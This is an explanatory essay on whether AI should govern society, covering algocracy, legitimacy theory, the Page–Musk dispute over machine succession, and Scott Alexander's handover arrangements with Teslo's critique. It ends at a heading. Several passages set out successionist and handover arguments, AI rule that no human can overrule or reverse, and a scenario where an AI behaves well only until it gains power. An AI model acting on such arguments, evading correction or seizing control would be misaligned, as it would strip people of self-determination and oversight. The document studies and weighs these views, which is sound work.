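# Should humans or AI govern the future? The public debate, and the worry that a narrow group controls AI

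## Two questions: who should steer advanced AI, and whose values guide it

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps tax offices choose whom to audit and sorts the news that voters read. As it grows more capable, people disagree about how much more it should do. Some want parliaments, courts and other human institutions to keep final authority over AI. Others think a capable enough AI with good aims would run society better than people have, and should be allowed to. A second dispute concerns the handful of companies that build the most capable systems. Many people doubt that the leaders of these companies should decide such questions for everyone.

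In 2019 this still seemed an academic question. In *A Seat at the Negotiating Table for AI?*, Ziesche (2019) asked whether AI would govern or be governed under a future system of global rules, and noted that United Nations bodies had only just begun to discuss the risks. On 1 December 2026, *Time* published an opinion piece, Marshall's *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026), on the prospect that key decisions across the world could soon pass from humans to machines.

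Whether final authority should rest with human institutions or with AI is a separate question from which humans shape AI while they still can. In *Governance of the A.I., by the A.I., and for the A.I.* (2023), a law article written with help from ChatGPT, Torrance and Tomlinson discuss humanity governing AI and AI governing humanity separately. That distinction helps with the first question, but it leaves out which people would govern AI on humanity's behalf. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes a natural instinct that something so important to prosperity should belong to everyone and not to "a small group of people in one country". He attributes the instinct to people who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, so the worry about narrow control does not depend on AI ever ruling people.

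### The terms of the debate

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the views of a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, includes economic and military abilities in its definition. Nobody has built such a system yet. Those who expect one soon usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Ruxandra Teslo wrote in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that many circles there discuss this as perhaps only a few months away.

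An aligned AI reliably has the aims and restraints that its makers or users intend. Human goals are notoriously hard to define, as Ziesche notes, so they are hard to build into a machine. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with the dictator, so a large part of the dispute is about whose intentions should count.

Handover is a deliberate decision by humans to give AI the final say over important parts of government or over where society is heading. People call its supporters handoverists, though some support it reluctantly. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not prefer handover but could see no other outcome, and who feared it less than he feared everyone dying. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. AI companies were arguing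 about handover by November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disavowed it, but Williams (2026) did not accept the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*.

Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humans as the leading form of life, even at the cost of human interests. A successionist can accept a future without humans, while a handoverist can want AI in charge because humans would live better that way. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label is too narrow because it leaves out people who would also see the biological species replaced, but by uploaded or otherwise transformed versions of themselves.

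Algocracy is rule in which algorithms make or strongly constrain public decisions. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), takes the word from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who compared markets, which constrain people through prices, with bureaucracies, which use laws and regulations, and algocracies, which use algorithms. Algocracy doesn't require superintelligence. Danaher mentions an automated system in Massachusetts that used facial recognition to revoke driving licences.

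### Four degrees of delegation

Arguments about "letting AI decide" often go wrong because the phrase covers very different arrangements. Danaher borrows a set of labels from the debate over military drones. With a human "in the loop", a robot fires only on command; with a human "on the loop", it fires by itself but someone can override it; with the human "out of the loop", nobody can. He applies the labels to tax enforcement, and a tax office also serves to illustrate a slightly finer scale:

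1. AI advises. A program flags tax returns that look odd, and an inspector reads the list and chooses whom to audit.
2. AI decides with human approval. The program picks the people and drafts the audit orders, but no order goes out until an inspector signs it.
3. AI decides and humans can overrule it. The orders go out automatically. An inspector or a judge can cancel any of them afterwards.
4. AI decides and nobody can overrule it. The orders go out, and no inspector, judge or minister has the power to stop them.

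Full handover is step four applied to a whole society. Teslo quotes a version by the essayist Scott Alexander, in which people who had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was aligned would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

An institution could move from step three to step four without noticing, even though the difference on paper is enormous. Danaher points out that some systems rely on factors too complex for humans to follow, so the person with the power to object has no basis for an objection. He also cites the human-computer chess teams of the early 2010s, where top-ranked players could be a handicap because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine. A tax office that found the same thing about its best inspectors would have a good reason to tell them to stop interfering. After some years of that, the inspectors would still have the formal power to overrule the system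 but would not use it in practice.

### Good results and fair procedure

Whether any of these steps is acceptable depends partly on what gives anyone the right to rule. Philosophers call this the question of legitimacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if its people believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it meets some standard that justifies its power, whatever people believe. The arguments below concern the normative sense, so a poll of people's beliefs cannot settle them.

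*Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism* (Destri, 2020) describes two main ways to defend democracy. On the results-based view, a way of making decisions has authority because of its results, such as less crime or greater well-being. On the procedural view, the way of deciding has value in itself, for instance because everyone a decision affects can understand it and have a say.

Someone who cares only about results has no objection in principle to step four, because a machine that governs better has the better claim to govern. Philosophers still defend this kind of view. According to a review of M. Brinkmann's *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy*, Brinkmann values consent and democracy only so far as they promote justice. Joseph Raz's well-known account of authority could also justify rule by a machine. For Raz, an authority is justified if people do better at what they already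 have reason to do by following its directives than by working things out for themselves, and an AI that really did know better might meet that test. Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, asked even less of a ruler, holding that a sovereign stays legitimate for as long as it protects its subjects.

John Locke would have refused a handover of power to AI, because he held that political power over free people needs their consent and that even consent cannot make it absolute. Teslo's objection is similar, since she does not see how a handover would involve the consent of most of humanity.

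Danaher thinks both results and procedure matter. Judging by results alone would let a court treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced more accurate verdicts, while judging by procedure alone would accept a process that treated everyone with respect but reliably ended in disaster. Most people reject both conclusions, and then they have to decide how much of one standard to give up for the other.

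### Plato's guardians

The proposal to let the wise rule is much older than computers. Plato thought that ruling takes knowledge, and that most people lack it and are bad at recognising who has it. He wanted to give power to carefully educated guardians who, according to an essay on the History News Network, would have no family or money to distract them. The piece *Robert Dahl* (2019), on the website Democracy Paradox, notes that no state has put this into practice and that Plato partly abandoned it in a later work. But it likens communist central planning to Plato's proposal, and predicts that something similar will return as technology gives people more confidence in experts.

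The political scientist Robert Dahl devoted two chapters of *Democracy and its critics* (1989) to the idea, one of them a critique. In an essay drawn from a book on the control of nuclear weapons, Dahl argues that guardians would need moral knowledge of the public good, the technical means to achieve it, and virtue, by which he means the ability and the will to pursue it.

An AI might meet these requirements very unevenly. Technical knowledge is the easiest to grant, since AI has gone from chatbots to the Riemann hypothesis in two years, as Buterin remarks. Moral knowledge is harder to grant because no established science determines which goal a society should optimise for, as Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. They also doubt that a single goal could ever be adequate. Requiring virtue raises more or less the same problem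 as alignment, and Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals.

In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko summarises and rejects Dahl's three arguments against rule by guardians. Dahl argued that ordinary people are no less competent about moral truth than any elite, that an elite which knew the moral truth would not act on it unless the people controlled that elite, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko answers that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

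Dahl's claim about moral competence looks the weakest when applied to a machine, since he was comparing humans with other humans. His claim about control becomes an engineering question, because nobody can assume that a machine would have or lack the self-interest of a human elite. The point about who picks the elite applies just as strongly to AI, because somebody has to certify that an AI is fit to rule. In the passage that Teslo quotes, Alexander would have people determine that the AI is aligned "to our own satisfaction", and it matters a great deal who "our" refers to.

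### Danaher's argument against algocracy

Danaher builds on a problem that the political philosopher David Estlund found in the results-based view. If good results make a decision legitimate, and some people know better than others which decisions will bring them, then power should go to those people. Estlund calls this epistocracy, and he resists it because a government owes its citizens reasons they can follow. Danaher replaces Estlund's experts with algorithms. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, and so threatens the government's right to make the decisions.

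Danaher separates this from the familiar complaint about privacy, because a taxpayer could agree to every use of her data and still not know why the system picked her.

Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an example. People used to stock shelves in ways others could understand, with books in one place and kitchen goods in another. Amazon's program instead gives each item a barcode and sends it wherever there is space, so unrelated things lie side by side. This method wastes less and works faster, but workers can't find anything without a program to plot the route. Danaher fears that public administration will change in the same way, from programs officials can follow to ones nobody can, with a sensible reason for each change.

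Danaher thinks it is not enough for people to know roughly what a system is for, as the warehouse workers do. If citizens are moral equals, the state may not coerce them on grounds they cannot examine, though they need not understand every detail. He also doubts that governments will simply build systems people can understand, because trade secrets and official secrecy protect many algorithms, machine-learning systems generate their own rules, and programmers stack new programs on old ones until no one person can understand the whole.

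He does not want to dismantle systems that do good, such as a program that would catch tax evasion short-staffed tax offices miss. He looks for ways to live with these systems but finds each one inadequate. European law already required human review of some automated decisions when he wrote, but judges would have to rely on experts to explain the software, which brings back epistocracy. Personal AI assistants could interpret the other systems for their owners, but someone else would have to build those assistants too.

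Danaher's argument depends heavily on the premise that people must be able to understand decisions and take part in making them. Anyone who judges government purely by results will reject that premise and ask what the harm is if the right people get audited. Existing governments hardly meet the standard either. Danaher admits that citizens already defer to experts, but replies that this is a compromise worth escaping if they can. His reply is fair, but it makes his test an ideal that human government also fails, and so a weaker reason to prefer humans to machines. If he is right, however, the problem starts long before humans hand over control, because an inspector at step two who signs orders she cannot explain has already failed the test.

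### A fairer machine, and its builders

Distrust of human rulers makes machine rule more attractive. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture summary from the University of Oxford, lists bias, favouritism and arbitrariness among the human failings that are reasons to govern people by general rules, and suggests that advanced AI could help people overcome these failings without such rules. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Danaher discusses, argues that automation protects minorities because it takes discretion away from officials. He even suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who could count on officials' bias in their favour. By this reasoning, if the leaders of AI are as alike as their critics maintain, that is an argument for giving machines more say.

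But those same leaders oversee the building of the machine. Danaher declines to endorse Zarsky for a related reason. Someone has to turn a problem into instructions and the instructions into code, and bias can enter at either step. Careful builders can look for bias and remove some of it, so a machine may well be fairer than the people who made it, but the public would mostly have to take the builders' word for that.

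Keeping AI out of government does not settle who should control it. Ziesche describes a proposal under consideration at the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group, to prevent later rule by AI. It called for either centralised control over AI development or close surveillance of projects, with the ability to shut them down. Whoever exercised that control would have a great deal of power in the meantime.

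How much the builders' values matter depends on the step. At step three, a court that finds the tax program unfair to some group can cancel the audits and order the office to change the program. At step four, the builders' mistake stays in force until the machine decides to correct it.

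## The Page–Musk quarrel and the view that machines should succeed humans

Plato wanted his guardians to rule for the good of the people under them, and most proposals for government by AI share that aim. Successionists drop it, since they could accept a future without humans. Many people first heard of their view through an argument that Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had at a birthday party.

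The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, dates the argument to 18 July 2015, at a party he attended that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley, California. Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He thought life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried that fear of AI might delay this or lead the military to take AI over. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk a "specieist" (more often spelled speciesist), meaning someone who treats a life form as inferior because it runs on silicon instead of carbon.

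For the *New York Times* report *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) spoke to two people who attended the party, and also place it in July 2015. In their version, Page expected humans to merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023) instead puts the quarrel at a party in 2013 and reports that Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." The 2015 date looks more likely, since Tegmark was there and names the day. But Isaacson also reports that Musk raised the subject almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house, so they may well have had the argument more than once.

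Page does not seem to have given his own public account of the quarrel. His side comes from Musk, guests at Musk's party and Tegmark. Tegmark had reasons to be friendly to Musk, who had pledged that January to fund a research programme run by Tegmark's institute and whose endorsement appears on Penguin Random House's page for Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Still, Tegmark's portrait of Page is warm. Page also spoke in favour of human survival at least once, when in 2014 he called Musk's plan to "back up humanity" on Mars a worthy goal (Fortune, 2023).

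### The founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk told a jury in Oakland on 28 April 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015, for betraying its nonprofit mission. The story suited his case because it presented the company's founding as an act of protection. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes". The jury rejected his claims on 18 May because he had sued too late, Semafor reported, so the verdict did not settle whose account was right.

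The insult was probably one of several reasons Musk helped found OpenAI. He had invested in DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and was dismayed to learn at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy it. He tried to raise money to stop the sale and, in Isaacson's account, told DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Google bought it anyway. Metz and colleagues cite both his anger over DeepMind and his alarm at Page's optimism as motives. A few weeks after the 2015 party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and the company was founded later that year. OpenAI also helped end Musk's friendship with Page. Fortune dates the real break to Musk's recruitment of Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists, for the new company.

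Musk had two complaints about Page: he did not mind if machines replaced people, and he was in a position to act on that opinion. OpenAI's founders meant to address the second complaint by making AI that no single person or company controlled, with many competing systems to check one another. Metz and colleagues report that by late 2017 Musk was trying to take control of OpenAI himself.

### How Musk's statements changed

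A year before the party, on 3 August 2014, Musk posted on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, more and more probable. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing left to do. On 2 April 2025 Musk made much the same forecast, but without "hope" or "unfortunately", writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence." *The Silicon Man*, an essay in the magazine *Arena*, quotes both posts.

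His other statements moved in the same direction, though not steadily. In the spring of 2023, while starting his own AI company, xAI, he told Isaacson that an AI built to seek truth would probably want to preserve humanity, "because we are an interesting part of the universe", which already made human survival depend on the AI's interest in people. In 2024 he predicted that biological intelligence would shrink to less than 1% of the total and could serve as a "backstop" if silicon proved brittle, and in early 2026 he wrote that AI bots would be "more human than human". *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, from the critical newsletter Oligarch Watch, collects these remarks as signs of contempt for people.

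Under oath that April, however, Musk sounded much as he had in 2015, saying that AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. By November, Teslo thought Musk had come to accept succession, and quoted him calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a survey of AI leaders' statements that describes Musk as fearing in 2015 that humans would end up as AI's pet Labrador and accepting this in 2026.

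Most of these statements are predictions, and someone can predict a thing without wanting it. The "success condition" remark expresses approval, but it was reported second-hand and without context. Musk is clearly more certain of this outcome than he was, and he has mostly stopped expressing regret about it in public. It is harder to tell whether he now wants what Page wanted, especially since his courtroom statements helped his lawsuit and his forecasts help sell his AI.

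### From *Mind Children* to *The Silicon Man*

Tegmark traces Page's position to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* inspired a generation of people who shared his hope. The title expresses the central idea that intelligent machines would be the offspring of human minds instead of human bodies. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), gave what Tegmark calls a passionate defence of the view at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk also attended the conference, which took place six months before the party.

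Sutton has since made the case in more detail in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable for four reasons: no government or organisation can speak for humanity and arrange the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He describes the change as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he says, whereas designed minds will understand themselves and design others. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again called AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and said people should embrace it with courage and pride.

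Patel accepted all four premises, but the first is weaker than it looks, because governments can agree to forbid one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Even if Sutton is right about what will happen, that doesn't make it good, and he admits that some possible outcomes are bad.

In *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis goes further and suggests that building superintelligence may be the purpose of human life. Carbon compounds can organise themselves into living things, but computer chips cannot, so something like humans had to come first and make the chips. Davis means "purpose" in the sense that a finch's beak is for cracking nuts, which requires no designer. The comparison does not quite work, since finches have such beaks because cracking nuts helped earlier finches survive, whereas the prospect of descendants making computers did not help our ancestors survive.

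She raises another difficulty with her own argument, taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If aliens had bred humans for food, humans would have a purpose, but few would think it gave their lives meaning. A purpose worth embracing must also be good. Her case therefore depends on whether the superintelligence would be good, which she calls the most tenuous part.

It is unclear how many people hold such views. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but doubts that the position is common. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) cites both the Page–Musk quarrel and a news report that effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, don't care whether AI replaces humans. Parekh notes that Alexander favours only a handover that serves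 human interests, and that he says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

### The argument in steps

Without the cosmology, the successionist argument is short:

1. The value of a life depends on what the mind living it is like, for instance on its happiness, understanding or love. Its species and its material make no difference.
2. Machines could have these things, and could have far more of them than humans do.
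3. A future in which machines take the place of humans could therefore be better than one in which humans remain.

The first step is the easiest to accept, because if a machine really could suffer, we would have a poor excuse for ignoring it just because it is made of silicon. Musk's answer, that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe, does not contradict this, because a conscious machine would be precious for the same reason. But if humans and digital minds matter equally, pushing a human aside to make room for a digital mind is just as wrong as enslaving a digital mind because of what it is made of. People can also favor humans while accepting that both matter equally, just as parents can believe that all children matter equally and still take special care of their own.

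### Would the machines be conscious?

Page's reported remarks about machine consciousness are in tension. At dinner before the argument, he told Tegmark that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. In Isaacson's account, he asked why consciousness would not be just as valuable in a machine, a question that assumes consciousness matters a great deal.

Tegmark agrees that consciousness is irrelevant to how dangerous an AI is. A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. But consciousness matters enormously to whether a successor is worth having. If the machines are not conscious, a galaxy full of them contains no happiness, however clever they are, and replacing humanity with them would destroy everything that is valuable according to the first step.

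Successionists can reply that nothing known about consciousness shows that it requires carbon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2003 that silicon processors "could in principle do the trick as well", a passage that Oligarch Watch quotes, and he has suggested that machines might need fewer resources than humans to be satisfied. If so, the same supply of energy could support many more good lives. Digital minds could also copy themselves easily, as Davis points out. But no accepted test can yet establish whether a given machine is conscious, and asking it is of limited use because it learned to talk from people who often describe their feelings. A mistake would also be very hard to correct, because if machines that felt nothing had replaced humans, nobody would be left to discover it.

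### Would their values be worth having?

At seventeen Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning about AI, argued that superintelligence should be humanity's provisional purpose, because it would be more likely than any human to find out what is right and do it. By about 2005 he had changed his mind. According to Davis, he no longer believed that the universe contains any goodness for a machine to find, so he expected a superintelligence to pursue whatever goal its makers gave it. In his famous example, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything, including the owner, into paperclips.

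Davis answers with a dilemma. If some things really are good, a far greater intelligence should be able to discover them. If nothing is, then a universe of paperclips is no loss, because nothing ever mattered. This leaves out at least two possibilities. Things might matter because there are beings who care about them, even if goodness doesn't exist independently of those beings. A child's pain is bad for the child either way. A machine might also know what is good and not be moved by it. Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, whatever the goals are, so by his definition more intelligence doesn't guarantee better goals.

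When Patel suggested giving AI "prosocial" values, Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. That is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to programme morality into a machine, but it makes the difficulty worse, because if there are no such values, it is hard to see why the machines' values should be an improvement. Davis's argument works only if moral truth exists and machines can discover it, while Sutton seems content to let values drift.

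Sutton and Davis can both argue that humans set a low standard. Sutton thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad, and Davis notes that what people now call moral progress would have looked alien to earlier civilisations. Patel responded that there are many kinds of change, and that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar still had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks were planning.

### Children who outgrow their parents

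The comparison with children is the successionists' most persuasive reply. Parents expect their children to outlive them and hope they will do better. They don't usually demand that their grandchildren share all their opinions, and they would think it monstrous to hold a gifted child back to stay in charge. Sutton says people can choose to see AIs as "our offspring" and be proud of them, or to be horrified. He also warns against feeling entitled because we were here first. Davis adds that these offspring would inherit a great deal, since today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, from ancient texts to social media posts. She compares their makers to the immigrants at Ellis Island, who left their old cultures behind so their children could live better.

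The comparison does help against the common fear that a distant future would be a disaster simply because its beings and their values were strange to us. The present is very different from the Bronze Age, and that difference doesn't make it a disaster.

The comparison between AIs and children does less to justify replacement. People die whether or not they have children, and their children do not normally cause their deaths. A human child also arrives with feelings much like its parents', whereas a machine trained on human writing may or may not care about anyone. Kinship is not enough even among humans. As Patel observed, the Nazis were human, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. Parents who accept that they can't plan a child's life still try to raise the child to be honest. The analogy therefore supports taking great care over what AIs learn to value, a point Sutton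 was willing to grant.

### Who may choose

Even if the machines would be conscious and kind, and would have far better lives than people do, it would not follow that anyone may harm other people to bring about the change. The third step of the argument is to add up the value in two futures and choose the larger sum, which leaves out the complaint of the people who would lose their future. It is also not obvious why one future has to exclude the other, since machines could flourish without taking the Earth in a universe as large as the one Page wanted to fill.

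Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a critic who thinks the whole doctrine of machine succession is a version of "might makes right". The criticism is unfair to Davis, who at least asks whether the successors would be good, but it fits Page's reported expectation that the best intelligence would win the competition for resources.

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, "rather than imposed on people." He also pointed out that most of humanity already has no say over who controls nuclear weapons, and little over what governments do. That is true, but he treats it as a reason to worry less about people losing the influence they have, when it is a reason to give them more. His call for voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can stop succession, since those who object would then have it imposed on them. The immigrants at Ellis Island decided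 for their own families, but a company that built humanity's successor would also be deciding for everyone else's children.

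## Scott Alexander's case for handing control to aligned AI

A person can reject all of Page and Sutton's hopes and still want AI to govern. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended that position in an October 2026 essay called *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, though critics tend to treat the two as one, and finds it plausible that aligned AIs in control would serve human interests best.

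Successionists and handoverists have different aims, but they could still put the same AI in charge. If that AI turned out to be bad for people, a successionist might not mind, but a handoverist would have to call it a failure and would want to undo it. So handoverists have a strong reason to ask, before agreeing to hand over power, whether people could take it back.

### The state as a service provider

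One way to argue for handover is to treat the state as a service provider, whose work AI could take over like any other work. A state pays pensions, issues passports and maintains roads, and few people care who at the passport office handles their form. Most would be pleased if a program did it in an hour instead of a month. On this view, an election is a rather crude way for customers to complain to their supplier, since each voter gets one choice every few years between a few bundles of policies. An AI that asked everyone in detail what they wanted might serve them better.

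But a state also decides which services there will be, who pays for them and who goes to prison. If half a town wants a hospital and the other half wants a flood wall, even a perfect supplier can't deliver either until somebody chooses between them. An AI might choose more fairly than a town council, as a handoverist could argue, but it would then be ruling the town and would need whatever justification rulers need.

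Governments have needed people to pay taxes and fight wars, which gives people some power over them and gives even a cynical government a reason to keep its people reasonably content. Teslo found that people in San Francisco treat the permanent displacement of human labour almost as a given. If they are right, a state run by AI would not need its citizens, and it would look after them only as long as it wanted to.

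### Five arrangements

Teslo complains that it is hard to find a concrete account of what handover would look like in practice, and she recommends Alexander's essay as a good place to start. Alexander describes five versions, which Parekh illustrates with a slider that runs from human rule today through Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels and Night Watchman to God. The names allude to existing institutions and ideas, and how those work gives a fair idea of what humans could still decide or reverse under an AI version.

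"Kemalist" refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic in 1923. After his death, the Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of his secular principles. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and forced others out in 1971 and 1997, and each time civilians eventually governed again. An AI in the army's role would let people elect governments, pass and repeal laws, and make most of their own mistakes. It would step in only when they crossed certain lines, but they could not overrule it when it did. A lot would depend on who drew those lines and whether anybody could change them. Turkey's generals and voters often disagreed about what threatened the republic, and an AI guardian of democracy would face the same problem when a popular president started to dismiss judges.

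With President Claude, an AI (Anthropic's model Claude) takes over an existing office. In a presidential system, the legislature writes the laws and controls the money, courts can block the president's orders, and the president's term runs out. If all of that stayed in place, humans would still make the laws and could end the experiment by electing somebody else. This would make President Claude the easiest of the five to reverse, as long as the election result was enforced. Human presidents who lose elections leave partly because soldiers and civil servants would refuse to help them stay. If AIs had replaced most of the soldiers and civil servants as well, a vote to remove the president would take effect only if those AIs carried it out.

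A Parliament of Angels would divide power among many AIs, so that one AI's error need not become law. How much this helps depends on how different the AIs are. Suppose, for illustration, that three AIs are each wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if they are copies of one model, they will all make the same mistakes, and the majority will be wrong as often as a single AI. Humans would keep a good deal of control if each district could choose and dismiss its own AI, but none if the AIs filled vacant seats themselves.

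A night-watchman state is a government that only protects people against violence, theft and fraud. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended such a state in 1974. Under an AI watchman, people would decide for themselves about schools, religion, work and most of what parliaments now deal with. They could hardly dismiss the watchman, though, because if any army could switch it off, it couldn't keep the peace between armies. It would also have to decide what counts as a threat, which might include a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses or a country building a second superintelligence to get rid of the first. Each such decision would extend the watchman's job a little, and no court could narrow it again.

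How much an AI decides is separate from whether people can take its power back. An AI president might decide a great deal for four years, while an AI watchman might decide very little forever. Someone who mainly fears interference in daily life should prefer the watchman, and someone who mainly fears a permanent mistake should prefer the president.

Under the "God" version, humans lose on both counts. Teslo tentatively thinks Alexander favours this version. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Humans would make only the decision to start, and after that they could reverse only what the AI allowed.

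A good argument for handing control to a fully aligned AI god is that it could choose any other arrangement if that were better. If people really are better off governing themselves with a watchman in the background, the god would know that and set things up accordingly, so letting it decide could only improve on people choosing an arrangement themselves. The argument is valid, but it depends on the alignment being certain. A god with slightly wrong values would keep applying them to everything, whereas an elected AI president with the same flaw would do some damage and then lose the next election.

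Handing control to an aligned AI also raises the question of what it should be aligned with. A newsletter article from Forethought, a research group, discusses whether to hand off to AIs that stick to current moral practice or to AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these are far from current practice. Its author prefers the reflective kind and is very worried about AIs that lock in the moral beliefs of people in the twenty-first century. The worry is reasonable, since few people today would want a machine to have locked in the morals of 1700. But a reflective AI would be harder to check, because if it began to do something that struck everyone as wrong, its overseers would have no easy way to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or had been misaligned from the start.

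The milder arrangements might not stay mild. Mowshowitz considers some of the proposed alternatives to handover too unstable to last, and the same doubt applies to an AI president with a four-year term. He quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who says that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal, because those that do succeed. Countries might do the same. If a country whose legislature never blocked its AI president grew twice as fast as its neighbours, the neighbours' legislatures would face strong pressure to stop blocking their own AI presidents.

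### Teslo's reply

Teslo published *Handing over humanity* on 11 November 2026. She writes for people who think something about humanity is worth preserving, and warns them that even the futures they consider good may preserve much less of it than they imagine. She doesn't try to persuade those who would welcome human extinction, because she feels there is little she can say to them.

Teslo objects most to the loss of self-determination. After a handover, she writes, people would live in comfort but would no longer choose where their civilisation was heading. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there. According to a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, she later told the *New York Times* that this inverts Silicon Valley's founding myth, because for the first time technologists have the stated goal of reducing human agency. Her claim is accurate about the god arrangement but too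 sweeping about the industry, where several leaders deny having that goal.

A defender of Alexander could reply that most people have little agency to lose. One vote among a hundred million almost never changes a government, and a generous AI might give someone who works two jobs to pay the rent far more control over her own life. That reply works for personal control, but Teslo means control over where society goes, which people can only have together. There is some evidence that people value this for its own sake. Colonial governments often claimed to run a country better than its inhabitants would, and independence movements sought self-rule whether or not that was true. The comparison is imperfect because those governments also exploited the people they ruled, and nobody knows how many would have rebelled against a kind and competent empire.

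The loss would affect private life too. If machines do all the work, Teslo sees almost no satisfying way for people to remain useful to one another, and even their relationships look uncertain to her. She finds the promised utopia closer to a dystopia. This part of her case is about automation, not who governs. People could lose their jobs to machines under an ordinary parliament, and a god that cared about human usefulness might protect some of it. But if people became miserable, a parliament could change course, while nobody could insist that a god do so.

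Her objection about missing consent is hard to meet. The people best placed to determine that an AI is aligned work for the company that built it, and nobody elected them. A worldwide referendum would be better, but the handoverists would probably lose it, since Williams reports that the idea is unpopular with the general public. Even a large majority would be committing the minority, and everybody born later, to an arrangement they had not chosen. Ordinary elections also bind the losers, but this is tolerable because the losers can try again in a few years, a chance that a permanent handover would take away.

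Teslo also doubts that anyone could confirm that the AI is benevolent. Before a handover, humans can still correct the AI or switch it off, so an AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well. It would lose that reason after the handover, but all the evidence about its benevolence would come from before. People have always had this problem with human rulers, many of whom were modest and reasonable until they took office. Constitutions dealt with it by making rulers removable, not by making people better judges of character, and a full handover would rule out removing the AI.

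She also writes that the people who build AI warn it could kill everyone, so she expected them to have a fairly definite idea of the good future that would justify the risk, but she did not find one. Alexander at least tries to supply it. She grants that handover may never happen, because being close to a technology does not make people good at predicting its effects on society. But she is sure that supporters of handover are sincere and that nobody should dismiss their talk as marketing.

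The argument that is hardest for Teslo to answer comes from the resigned AI company employee she quotes. If he is right that nobody can stop superintelligence, people may have to give up self-determination to stay alive. Refusing to hand over control is no use if people cannot keep it, so anyone who agrees with Teslo's objections has to take seriously the alternative Mowshowitz prefers, which is not to build superintelligence at all.

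### How many people hold the view

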